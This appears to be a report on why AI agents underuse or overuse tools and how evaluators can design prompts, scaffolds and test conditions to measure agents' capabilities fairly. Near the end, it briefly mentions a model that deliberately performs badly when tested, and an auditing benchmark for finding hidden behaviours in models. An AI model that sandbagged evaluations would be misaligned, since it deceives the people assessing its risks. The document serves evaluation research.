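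Like the tests by Blankenstein and colleagues, these experiments tested how models choose between equivalent tools. Every request required a function call, so the experiments couldn't show whether a better description makes a model use a tool it would otherwise not use. They also had no requests where the right choice was to call neither tool. Telling a design agent to apply a filter "whenever possible" might well increase its use of filters, including on pictures that the filter makes worse.

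### The "think" tool, with and without instructions

In March 2025, Anthropic published an experiment that separates the effect of making a tool available from the effect of showing a model how to use it. The tool, called "think", adds a piece of text to a log. Simon Willison points out in a blog post on *The "think" tool* that it does nothing at all. It can only help by giving the model a chance to reason between other tool calls.

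Anthropic's *The "think" tool* reports results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet on τ-Bench, the benchmark with simulated customers. In the airline part, the agent has to follow complicated rules about bookings, baggage and refunds. The rules in the retail part are simpler. If $p_i$ is the chance of success on task $i$, the score for $k$ attempts over $n$ tasks is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i^{\,k},$$

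which is the average chance that all $k$ attempts succeed. On a task that an agent gets right 80% of the time, the chance of five successes in a row is only 33%.

| Set-up | Airline, one attempt | Airline, all of five | Retail, one attempt | Retail, all of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No think tool | 33.2% | 10.0% | 78.3% | 58.3% |
| Extended thinking instead of the tool | 41.2% | 16.0% | 77.0% | 54.8% |
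| Think tool alone | 40.4% | 10.0% | 81.2% | 62.6% |
| Think tool with instructions and examples | 58.4% | 34.0% | not given | not given |

(Extended thinking is a mode in which the model reasons at length before it starts to respond.)

Making the tool available raised the airline score by about 7 percentage points on a single attempt, and adding instructions raised it by another 18. On the stricter measure of five successes in a row, the tool alone made no difference, but the tool with instructions more than tripled the score. The text of Anthropic's post gives slightly different single-attempt scores, 37.0% without the tool and 57.0% with the tool and instructions, which is still a gain of 20 points.

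Anthropic didn't publish how often Claude called the tool with or without instructions on when to think, so it's unclear whether the instructions corrected underuse. Without them, Claude may have underused the tool by seldom calling it, or it may have called it often but written unhelpful thoughts.

Anthropic also did not test the same instructions and examples without the think tool, so it is unclear how much of the 18 points came from better use of the tool. The instructions told Claude to list the relevant rules and check a planned action against them before doing anything. The examples went through particular cases, such as a regular member with three tickets and two checked bags for each, who has to pay $150. This text could help an agent follow the airline's policy even without the tool.

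Anthropic also used a think tool to get its published score of 62.3% on SWE-bench, the set of software repairs. The tool's description suggested when to call it, for example to brainstorm several fixes after finding the source of a bug. The tool improved performance by 1.6% on average, based on 30 samples with it and 144 without. A developer's benchmark score can therefore depend partly on advice about tools that another user's prompt wouldn't contain.

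The think tool is now largely obsolete. Anthropic later recommended extended thinking instead in most cases, because that feature had improved. But few experiments on newer models separate the effect of having a tool from the effect of being told how to use it as clearly as the think tool experiment did, even though that experiment lacked the condition needed to determine what the instructions did.

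### Worked examples and the position of instructions

A worked example can help models use the tool it demonstrates while drawing attention away from others. In GraphicBench, models often adjusted hue in the same place as the example plan did, and hardly ever applied the filters it left out. Faghih and colleagues found that adding a usage example to one of two identical tools led Qwen2.5-7B to use it 1.6 times as often as the other. The effect was much weaker for GPT-4.1, at 1.13 times.

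An agent given a long tool list with examples for only a few tools might therefore favour those few. This is an extrapolation, because the models in that experiment chose between only two copies of one tool.

In Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026), Thariq Shihipar similarly reports that the company's main rule used to be to give examples of tool use, but that examples now confine its newest models to a limited range of approaches. He recommends designing more expressive parameters instead. For example, a to-do tool whose status can be "pending", "in_progress" or "completed" already suggests how to use it.

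Anthropic deleted more than 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code for models such as Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that much of the deleted text was unnecessary for coding. The result doesn't show whether examples narrow tool choice, because Anthropic removed rules and repeated instructions along with the examples, and measured coding performance rather than the variety of tools the agent used.

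The think-tool results are consistent with this advice, because examples could have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet use one particular tool and could still restrict a stronger model that would have found a better approach without them. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still recommends examples for controlling the format and tone of answers, but advises developers to vary them enough that the model doesn't pick up unintended patterns.

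The best place for instructions also seems to have changed. In the think-tool experiment, Anthropic found that long or complex guidance worked better in the system prompt than in the tool's description. For Anthropic's Claude 5 models, Shihipar recommends putting instructions about a tool in its description. He recalls that earlier models sometimes needed instructions repeated, or gave more weight to those near the end of their context.

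Anthropic didn't publish measurements for either recommendation. The closest thing to a controlled test is Paipuru's revised CodeCompass prompt, which has a checklist at the end. The agent called the tool more often on hidden tasks with this prompt, but the checklist format may explain the increase, rather than the position. The difference could also be chance, since a gap at least this large would appear about 6% of the time if the two prompts were equally effective.

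### Brevity requests, step limits and effort

A request to be brief could reduce tool use if a model applies it to its work as well as its wording. GraphicBench's prompts asked for concise output, but Ki and colleagues didn't test prompts without that request. One set of instructions in OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide* asks for an immediate, concise answer and also forbids tool calls, so an agent that doesn't use its tools under that prompt is following instructions.

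The closest controlled evidence on the effect of asking for brevity comes from Sun and colleagues, who described tools as expensive and found that some models then skipped calls they needed. But a prompt about cost gives a model a reason to avoid tools, while a request for a short answer doesn't. Someone could test the effect of such a request by giving an agent the same tasks with and without "be concise" and counting the necessary calls it misses.

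Restrictive wording can also lower a score without changing how much work the agent does. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Sonnet 5* describes code-review prompts that tell the model to report only serious problems. Sonnet 5 may investigate as thoroughly as an earlier model, find the same bugs and then leave the minor ones out of its report. An evaluator who counted only reported bugs might conclude that the model was worse at finding them.

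Step limits give an agent fewer chances to experiment. Forward Future's summary of OpenAI's GPT-5 guide quotes a suggested limit of "an absolute maximum of two tool calls". An agent that has to search for a deferred photo filter would use one call to find it and the other to apply it, leaving none to look at the result or change the strength. The agent might reasonably skip the filter and use its calls for something the user asked for.

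Evidence on how call limits affect tool use is limited and mixed. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, capping calculator calls made Llama3.2-3B more accurate because the model had been using the calculator badly. The experiment involved only one tool, so it couldn't show whether a limit makes agents stick to familiar tools. A limit can change an agent's plan if the prompt mentions it, but otherwise it can only cut the work short.

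Many current models also have an effort setting, which controls how much they reason and often how readily they call tools. OpenAI says GPT-5's setting controls both, and Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 uses tools substantially more at high effort when it searches or writes code. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* warns that at low effort, Fable 5.1 is less likely than its predecessor to search and more likely to answer from memory.

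Effort has better experimental support than the other causes in this group, but raising it won't always make an agent notice a useful tool. In Engländer and colleagues' tests, higher effort made gpt-oss-120b more likely to use a planted solution on one benchmark but not on another.

### Developers' advice on using tools more or less

Anthropic and OpenAI both now warn developers about models that call tools too rarely or too often. The table gives examples, including some that involve subagents, which are other agents that a model can launch to handle part of a task.

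| Model | Tendency the developer reports | Suggested change |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Too many calls when a prompt written for older models urges tool use | Replace "You MUST use this tool when" with "Use this tool when" |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Starts subagents when a direct search would be enough | Explain when subagents are worth using |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Uses tools more readily than Sonnet 4.6, but less readily with thinking turned off | Explain why and how to use the tool |
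| Claude Fable 5.1 | Searches too little at low effort | Raise the effort, or ask it to look up unfamiliar and fast-changing names |
| GPT-6 Astra | May delegate too little to subagents, and may test small code changes too broadly | Say when to delegate and how much testing the change needs |

GPT-6 Astra's entry comes from OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. The model delegates too little and tests too much, which is another reason not to describe a model as generally reluctant or eager to use tools. A prompt that only asked it to use more tools might add unnecessary tests.

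An instruction that helps one model version can also harm the next. Anthropic says that wording such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" makes Opus 4.6 call tools too often, and that without it the model will probably still call tools that earlier models neglected. But newer versions don't always use tools more. Tabbit, in notes on Anthropic's later guide to Claude Opus 4.8, reports that this model favours reasoning over tool calls and starts fewer subagents by default.

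OpenAI recommended telling agents that use GPT-5.4, an older model, not to stop early if another tool call would probably improve the result, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Publishes Official Prompt Guidance for GPT-5.4*. This is better than asking for many calls because it ties each call to an expected benefit, but the model must still be able to tell when a call would help.

The companies have tested their models far more than outsiders can, so their warnings deserve some weight. But these guides don't include call rates before and after the suggested changes, or the effect on results. Developers can use the guides to choose which prompts to test, but not to predict how large the improvement will be.

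### Long tool lists

Longer lists make it harder for a model to find the right tool. In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026), the model chose the target tool 92.4% of the time when the list had 15 tools and 78.2% of the time when it had 640. With a set of Alibaba Cloud's tools, the definitions no longer fitted in the model's context when there were 752 or more.

*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites RAG-MCP, which found a clear decline in performance as the number of tools rose from 1 to 11,100. It also cites research in which adding tools similar to the right one reduced accuracy. A list of 50 very different tools may therefore be easier to use than a list of 20 similar ones.

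*The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) makes a related point about search systems. Showing a model 100 items instead of 10 made it almost certain that a relevant one was included, but accuracy fell by 10 to 16 percentage points and token use rose tenfold. The paper argues that the problem should be worse for tools, because an agent may have only 58 of them, and a scaffold that shows them all always includes the right one without having selected anything. The argument is reasonable, but the drop in accuracy may not be the same size for tools as for documents.

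The length of the tool list probably explains less of why agents neglect photo filters than these numbers suggest. A test with a target tool mostly measures whether the model picks the right tool for a request that needs one. But a design agent that leaves a picture unfiltered may never have looked for a tool, rather than having confused the filter with another one.

More tools can still be better if they are well made. The web agents that Lou and colleagues tested gained the most from the largest library, which had 437 human-made tools per site. However, a library that large can also make agents use more tokens and take more steps.

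### Short lists and the tools they leave out

Retrieval is the usual remedy for a long list. The scaffold searches the full set of tools and shows the model only the ones that look relevant. This makes the choice easier, but the model can't call a tool that the search has missed. For a task that needs one particular tool,

$$\Pr(\text{chosen}) = \Pr(\text{listed}) \times \Pr(\text{chosen} \mid \text{listed}).$$

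The results for 15 and 640 tools give a rough estimate of how often a search must find the right tool. Suppose the model chooses correctly 92.4% of the time when a list of 15 includes the right tool. To beat the 78.2% accuracy of the full list of 640, the search must then include the right tool more than $0.782 / 0.924 = 84.6\%$ of the time. The real threshold is probably higher, because the 15 tools that a search returns tend to be similar, which makes it harder to choose the right one.

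Retrieval worked better than listing all 640 tools in that study. With 3,616 tools to search, the best search method led to the right choice 81.6% of the time, compared with 72.1% and 70.6% for two earlier methods. So the search method can change an agent's measured use of a tool by about ten percentage points, even if the agent is equally good at choosing from every list it gets.

In *InData* (2025), a benchmark for data analysis, small models did better when they had only the tools from a verified solution to each question, while large models did better with all 100 tools. The paper attributes this to the large models' ability to handle long inputs and benefit from flexibility. One possible reason is that large models could solve some questions in a different way from the verified solution, using tools that weren't on the short list.

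*ToolChoiceConfusion* (Babu, 2026) took filtering much further, showing the model only one tool at each step. Babu argues that a tool can match the wording of a request and still be unnecessary, or useful only later, so the filter works out which tools form a path from the current state to the goal. In tests with 102 tasks, 100 tools and four models, it matched the overall success of the strongest comparable filter and used about 90% fewer tokens than showing all 100 tools.

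This could be a good way to build a reliable application, but it leaves the model very little to decide. If a filter shows only OpacityText at some step and the agent calls it, the choice to use opacity came mostly from the scaffold. The method also depends on knowing what the goal requires, which is easier for booking a flight than for making a poster look better.

Ordinary retrieval can also miss tools for optional improvements. A search for "birthday postcard with balloons" will probably find tools for creating text and importing pictures. It is unlikely to return a function for text opacity, even if the finished text hides the balloons. The agent could then appear to ignore opacity when the scaffold never showed it the function.

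Searching again during the task can help. *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* describes DTDR, a system that bases its searches on both the request and what the agent has done so far. DTDR improved retrieval and the success of function calls. A design agent could likewise render its postcard, notice the hidden balloons and search for a way to make text transparent. But when the scaffold leaves these later searches to the agent, the agent has to suspect that a useful tool exists. In the division test, the larger Qwen models mostly didn't look until the prompt included a sentence stating that one of the tools worked.

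## How evaluators can measure what an agent can do with its tools

An evaluator can often get an agent to use a tool just by adding a sentence to the prompt, as in the division test. Whether a test should include such a sentence depends on what the score is for.

### Three questions a score can answer

People usually want an agent's score to answer one of these questions:

- What could the model do at its best? A government asks this when it worries that a model could help someone break into a power company's network.
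- What will a particular product do? A design studio asks this before paying for a design agent.
- Which of several models is better? Anyone who reads a leaderboard asks this.

When an agent underuses its tools, its score underestimates what the model could do at its best, as in the hacking test where the debugger was never opened. A product's score, however, should reflect that underuse. The design studio can rely on the product's score only if the test used the product's own scaffold, prompts and tools.

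Tool underuse distorts a comparison between models when the scaffold suits one better than another. Suppose model A solves 12 of 50 tasks unaided and 40 with a hint about a tool, while model B solves 20 unaided and 25 with the hint. A leaderboard with a single scaffold would rank B first if the scaffold left out the hint and A first if it included the hint, though both results are correct.

### How much the scaffold changes scores

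*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models, each in all three scaffolds, on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, file reading and code. In the ReAct scaffold, the model alternates between reasoning and using tools. The second scaffold divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model writes a full plan before it can use any tools.

On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 got 56% right with ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 69% and 75%. Gemini therefore looks like the better model when both use ReAct, but Opus looks better when both use the other scaffold.

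This reversal is less certain than it looks. Opus's figures exclude runs that crashed because of a software fault triggered by errors in fetching web pages. If the crashes count as failures, Opus's gain shrinks from 28 points to 14, and Opus probably stays behind Gemini in both scaffolds. Excluding the crashes may inflate Opus's scores, since questions that need many web pages were presumably more likely to trigger the fault. The tools also differed between scaffolds. The ReAct agents had a full web browser instead of the search tool the others had, and they lacked a text editor.

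The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so comparing them is fairer. Gemini got 75% of the harder questions right with the planner, actor and rater, and 86% when it planned first. Planning first hurt Claude Haiku 4.5, which got only 23% of the easier questions right that way, 23 points less than with its best scaffold. So even with the same tools, scores can differ quite a lot depending on how the scaffold organises the work, and which arrangement is better can depend on the model.

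*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports similar interactions in a much larger set of 21,730 runs, with nine models and nine benchmarks. On website tasks, Claude models did better with BrowserUse, a scaffold built on browser-automation software, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, which works from screenshots. A leaderboard that used only one of these scaffolds would favour one company's models. Scaffolds built for a particular benchmark also usually beat a general-purpose one, in 9 of 12 comparisons on reproducing research papers and 11 of 12 on software repairs.

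Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed data from the same leaderboard and found that changing the scaffold substantially reordered the models on most benchmarks. They recommend testing in the scaffold people will use if the question is about typical deployment, and taking the best score from several scaffolds if it is about maximum capability. This is sensible, but the best of ten noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of two, so a fair comparison of maximum capability has to give every model about the same number of attempts.

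Some evidence also suggests that the choice of scaffold matters little. A model's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures it mostly with ReAct and a scaffold called Triframe, in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them before the agent takes one. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared these general scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI built for their own models. Across random resamples of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 did better with Claude Code than with ReAct in 50.7% of samples, which is practically a tie. GPT-5 did better with Codex than with Triframe in only 14.5%, so any real difference there probably favours Triframe.

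METR's result and the leaderboard's conflict less than they appear to. METR compared scaffolds that competent engineers had already refined, and its preliminary runs suggested that Opus did better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so each model already had the general scaffold that suited it. Kapoor and colleagues' general-purpose scaffold makes the model take every action by writing Python, which may suit some models badly. METR's time-horizon estimates are also imprecise, so it could have missed a moderate difference. Switching between two good scaffolds may change little, but an evaluator can't easily tell whether a scaffold is good for a particular model without trying another.

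### METR's guidelines and its current practice

In March 2024, METR published example guidelines for elicitation that deal directly with unused tools. Evaluators first give the model good tools and basic training in using them. They then sort its remaining failures into three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example involving tools or knowledge | What evaluators should do |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious: a simple fix works on nearly all tasks | The agent uses only a few of its tools even when they fit badly, such as fetching web pages from a command line when it has a browser | Fix it, even during the final test |
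| Tradeoff: a simple fix helps on some tasks but may do harm on others | The agent uses a tool in one place but not in another where it would have helped | Fix it during the final test, or work on it beforehand with practice tasks and count the failures that remain |
| Real: there is no obvious fix | The agent misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Work on it with practice tasks and count the failures that remain |

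Under METR's rules, an agent that never looks beyond the tools it usually uses is failing spuriously, and this shouldn't lower its score. METR also counts it as spurious when an agent submits an unchecked answer with plenty of tokens left. GoldiBench's agents did something similar when they stopped after one render.

Spurious failures and tradeoffs are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. An instruction to use more tools can look like a universal fix if evaluators don't check tasks that don't need them. METR's guidelines help a little. Under them, an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct a spurious failure, and the errors should mostly go in the same direction. An agent that sometimes ignores its browser and sometimes opens it needlessly doesn't meet the last condition.

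One of METR's remedies for spurious failures lets evaluators count the run as a success instead of fixing the problem and running the task again. This is too generous for unused tools, because an agent that ignored a tool might have used it badly if it had tried. Running the task again is safer. METR described its recommendations as informed guesses and hadn't yet carried out a full evaluation using them.

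METR also tried to measure how much elicitation improves performance. On 195 tasks, it found that OpenAI's training of GPT-4 after the initial training on text raised a simple agent's success rate from 5% to 30%. METR then raised it to 38% with better prompts, extra tools and a second model that rated possible actions, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant. At the time, these results suggested that evaluators would badly underestimate a model that had never learned to act as an agent, and that outsiders would struggle to improve a well-trained one much. Because METR made several changes at once, the 8-point gain doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

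*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR moved its tests to Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software. METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, partly because some of the others would have needed significant changes to the scaffold that handles tool calls. Even a long-running series of measurements by one organisation can therefore depend on how a model is designed to call its tools.

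Some users think METR's general scaffolds put certain models at a disadvantage. One commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a critique of METR's methods, mentions a general view that GPT models do better in Codex. Another points out that METR tested this and found no significant difference, but the test covered only one GPT model, GPT-5, which OpenAI has since replaced several times. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of METR's latest capability update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure".

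The 2024 guidance still has some influence. NAAIMES (2026), a guide to best practice in testing AI models, refers readers to four other documents, including METR's example protocol, for the details of agents' scaffolds.

### Guidance from AISI and the EU

In AISI's protocol, researchers run elicitation as an experiment. They establish a baseline, run a small pilot study, choose a type of analysis and keep test material out of the tuning material. They record failed attempts as well as successful ones. They also fix glaring failures and make sure that the agent uses external tools appropriately.

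AISI uses these experiments partly to represent different attackers, who vary in prompting skill, subject knowledge and computing budget. An expert hacker might tell an agent to open a debugger, while a beginner might not know that debuggers exist. One model could therefore need separate scores for different types of attacker.

The number of tokens an agent is allowed to use also affects its score. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, agents solved around 8% of a set of cybersecurity tasks only when they could use at least 10 million tokens. When AISI raised the limit from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million, one recent model's time horizon for such tasks, measured at an 80% chance of success, rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. But on HealthBench, a set of healthcare tasks, every model stopped improving within the usual limit.

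Tight limits can also make an agent less likely to try its tools, although AISI wasn't measuring tool choice. An evaluator who sees few tool calls under a tight limit should raise the limit before attributing the low count to the agent.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In its safety chapter, which covers the most capable models, signatories agree to "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" in their evaluations. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation abilities of people who might misuse the model, as well as the model's expected use, for example with "equivalent scaffolding and/or tool access".

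These two minimums can require different tests. A company might sell a model inside an office assistant with no debugger, while an attacker connects the same model to a full set of hacking tools. Testing the office assistant would reflect the expected use but not what the attacker could do. Conversely, the model may perform very differently in an evaluator's carefully tuned hacking scaffold than it does in the product.

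The Code's wording on tools is about access, but an agent can have access to a tool without ever calling it. The broader duty to minimise under-elicitation presumably covers this case, since the Code defines elicitation as measuring the full range of what a model can likely attain. But the Code doesn't require companies to check whether their agents used the tools. It calls for enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores, and adding unused tools to that list would be a small change. The Code also suggests that evaluation teams need at least 20 business days for most of the risks it covers, which should be enough to run a test with and without a hint.

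### How much help is fair

The argument for strong elicitation is that an evaluator may have a few weeks with a model, while its users have months or years. Only one user has to find a prompt that makes the agent use a neglected tool, and then others can copy it.

The objection is that helping the agent can change the task. Realising that a program needs a debugger is part of debugging, so an evaluator who tells the agent to use one has set an easier problem. Forcing the agent to call the tool removes even more of its work, especially if the scaffold also decides when to make the call and what to put in it.

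The two views can lead to conflicting interpretations of the same result in *AuditBench* (2026), which tests agents that investigate other models for hidden behaviours. One of the tools, text completion, has the investigated model continue a piece of text. In two-thirds of the runs that offered this tool, agents never called it. On one group of hidden behaviours, agents with the ordinary tool found the behaviours in only about 15% of runs, while a version whose scaffold automatically generated varied inputs uncovered them reliably.

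The 15% figure badly understates what the model and tool can do together. If anyone can download the scaffold, the higher figure is the right one for assessing risk. But the scaffold wrote the inputs and made the calls, so the higher figure doesn't measure the agent's own skill at investigating and shouldn't be used to predict what an agent would do with the plain tool.

Evaluators can decide such cases by asking whom they are standing in for, as Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* suggests. Testers can set an upper limit on what users will achieve if the testers are at least as skilled and well staffed as those users. The paper's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for terrorists who act alone. The same team couldn't stand in for everyone who will ever work on an openly available model, because scaffolds and training methods keep improving.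 Evaluators therefore need to repeat their tests as new methods appear.

By this reasoning, a hint is fair in a risk assessment if the relevant attacker could supply it. A professional hacker would know to suggest a debugger. A beginner might not, but could follow a guide that a professional had posted online. So leaving out a one-sentence hint is hard to justify when the model is widely available. A scaffold that makes exactly the right call at the right moment is less clearly fair, because building it may require someone who could already do the task.

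Something in a model's ordinary input can also unlock behaviour that the test didn't reveal. Redwood Research distinguishes this from help given by attackers. For instance, a file in a company's code might mention a tool and so act as a hint. Redwood Research worries most about a model that deliberately performs badly when tested. Hints are a poor remedy because such a model could ignore them, so evaluators may have to train it on similar tasks to bring out what it can do.

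Under METR's guidelines, a failure is spurious if evaluators could fix it by adding the same general information to every prompt, and real if the agent lacks a fact or hint that applies only to a particular task. The rule allows a prompt such as "Check whether any of the listed tools would help" but not "use the debugger here". This seems a good default for comparing models, because the agent still has to work out which tool fits the task. It may be too strict for a worst-case risk assessment, since an expert user can give task-specific advice.

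Even the strongest help may not bring out a model's best performance. Redwood Research points out that agents can do worse by imitating people than by using their own strategies. In RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. A demonstration based on how a person works could teach an agent to check too rarely.

### A test with five conditions

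A test can separate most of these effects by changing how much help the agent gets. Suppose, as an invented example, that an evaluation has 200 tasks. Reviewers judge that a special function would make a large difference on 50 of them and no difference on the other 150. The agent does the 50 tasks under each of these conditions:

| Condition | Tasks where the agent calls the function (of 50) | Tasks solved (of 50) | Overall score (of 200) |
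|---|---|---|---|
| Function removed | 0 | 10 | 50% |
| Function listed | 5 | 12 | 51% |
| Listed, with a hint that it may help | 36 | 30 | 60% |
| Listed, with a demonstration | 46 | 38 | 64% |
| Call required | 50 | 40 | 65% |

For now, the overall score is calculated as if the agent always solves 90 of the other 150 tasks. Making the function available adds only 1 point to the overall score, and full elicitation adds 14 more. The agent solves four times as many of the 50 tasks when it has to call the function, but an evaluator who ran only the first two conditions might conclude that the function was nearly useless.

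Most of the increase comes with the hint, so the agent mostly leaves the function unused because it doesn't think of it or doesn't consider it worth calling. The demonstration adds 8 tasks, probably because the agent learns how to use the function better. Requiring the call adds only 2. The agent still fails 10 tasks when it has to make the call, and more encouragement is unlikely to help with those.

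Other agents would produce different patterns:

| Agent | Removed | Listed | Hint | Demonstration | Required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't think to try the function | 10 | 12 | 30 | 38 | 40 |
| Can't operate the function | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 12 |
| Doesn't need the function | 40 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 39 |

The first two agents score almost the same when the function is only listed, but their scores differ when they are given the hint. If bad documentation is the only reason an agent can't operate a function, its score should stay low with the hint and rise sharply with the demonstration. The third agent solves about 40 tasks in every condition, so the reviewers were wrong to think it needed the function.

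The conditions don't distinguish an agent that never considered the function from one that considered it and thought it too expensive, because a hint could change the behaviour of both. To tell them apart, an evaluator could change the stated cost of a call or read what the agent wrote before acting. Reading transcripts can also reveal other problems. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* analysed 6,390 transcripts and found refusals and faults in tool use.

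#### Checking where the gain comes from

Evaluators can check whether a hint or demonstration helps with the task itself by giving the agent the same text but removing the function from its tools. If the agent then solves 18 of the 50 tasks instead of 10, up to 8 of the tasks it gained with the demonstration may not have depended on the function. Anthropic's think-tool experiment did not include this check.

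Removing a function completely can be difficult. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), agents that lost their command shell, Python tool or text editor usually found simple workarounds, and their performance fell only slightly. The paper suggests stronger measures, such as preventing agents from running shell commands through Python. Whether to block a workaround depends on what the evaluators want to measure. If ordinary users would have the workaround, leaving it open gives a fairer estimate of how much the function helps.

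The smaller differences in the example could easily be due to chance. Suppose that, with the hint, the agent solves 20 tasks it had failed and fails 2 it had solved. The gain of 18 tasks is 36 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 21 to 51. But if requiring the call leads the agent to solve only 4 tasks it had failed and fail 2 it had solved, the interval runs from about −6 to +14 points, so the requirement may not have helped. Evaluators who want to detect effects that small should run each task several times or use more tasks.

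#### Looking for harm on the other tasks

The 150 tasks that don't need the function show whether encouraging the agent to use it does any harm. Suppose that with the same hint, the agent calls the function on 45 of these tasks and solves 84 instead of 90. The agent solved 18 more of the 50 tasks that needed the function, so the net gain is 12 tasks, or 6 percentage points across all 200.

That may not carry over to a product, where the mix of tasks is different. The hint raises success by 36 points on tasks that need the function and lowers it by 4 points on the rest. If a share $w$ of the product's tasks need the function, the hint changes its overall success rate by

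$$36w - 4(1 - w)$$

percentage points. The product breaks even when $w$ is 10%. If only 5% of its tasks need the function, the hint lowers its success rate by 2 points, even though it raised the benchmark score by 6. A risk assessment can ignore this loss, because an attacker would include the hint only where it helped.

Such harm occurs in practice. In *AuditBench*, agents that could read summaries produced by Petri, an automated auditing tool, probed the model under investigation about a third as often as agents without the summaries. They also missed hidden behaviours that agents without the summaries would normally find.

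#### Writing the hints on separate tasks

Evaluators should write and revise the hint and the demonstration on tasks outside the 200. Otherwise they may keep changing the wording until the agent happens to solve those 200, or they may accidentally give away answers. Kapoor and colleagues found that the worked examples in one existing customer-service scaffold included actual tasks from the benchmark. By then they had already paid for the runs, and they had to discard that scaffold's results.

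METR suggests comparing the agent's score on the practice tasks with its score on the final ones. If the hint doubles the agent's success on the practice tasks but hardly changes it on the final ones, the evaluators have probably fitted the hint to the practice tasks.

#### Choosing a score

The evaluator can now match the results to the three questions, because a single number for all of them would mislead some readers. For a product that lists the function and offers no hint, the relevant result is 12 of 50. For a risk assessment, it is at least 30, because a one-sentence hint is easy to supply, and up to 40 if an attacker would know when the function applies. To compare models, the evaluator should test every model under the same five conditions and report whether their ranking changes across them.

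The full test runs the 50 tasks five times and the other 150 twice, for a total of 550 runs instead of the 200 in an ordinary evaluation. A smaller version would start with the conditions with the function listed and with the hint, because they show the largest difference here, and add the others only if the results differ. It would miss an agent that needs a demonstration, so it is a poor choice when the function is unfamiliar or badly documented.

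### What a report should disclose

*What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (2026) separates five things that an evaluation can measure: which tools the agent could see or call, which ones a search ranked highly, which ones the agent loaded or ran, how it used them, and what the outcome was. If a report gives only a success rate, it covers only the outcome, and readers can't tell whether an agent failed because of the search system, its own choices or the way it operated the tool.

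Companies often disclose less than this to the public. Under the EU Code, signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations for the EU's AI Office, but the summaries they publish need only describe the results at a high level. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies with the Code's elicitation requirements, but had to rely on what each company chose to reveal. Some secrecy is legitimate because a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability could help people who want to misuse it. A company could give such a prompt to regulators and still publish how much it changed the score.

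METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically. This is a useful promise, but an evaluator who had never tried a hint could make it honestly. The declaration means more if the report also lists what the evaluators tried. For an agent with many tools, a report should include:

- the tool list, with the names, descriptions and parameters exactly as the model received them;
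- when the model saw each definition, such as before it made its plan, after a search or never;
- the system prompt and any hints, examples or required calls, along with the separate tasks used to write them;
- the limits on tokens, time and calls, whether the model knew about them, and how often it reached them;
- the invocation rate on tasks that need each important tool, and separately on tasks that don't, with failed calls counted apart from successful ones, because Kapoor and colleagues found that on two benchmarks almost every run included at least one failed call;
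- the score under each condition, including the one with the tool removed, with the number of runs and the uncertainty.
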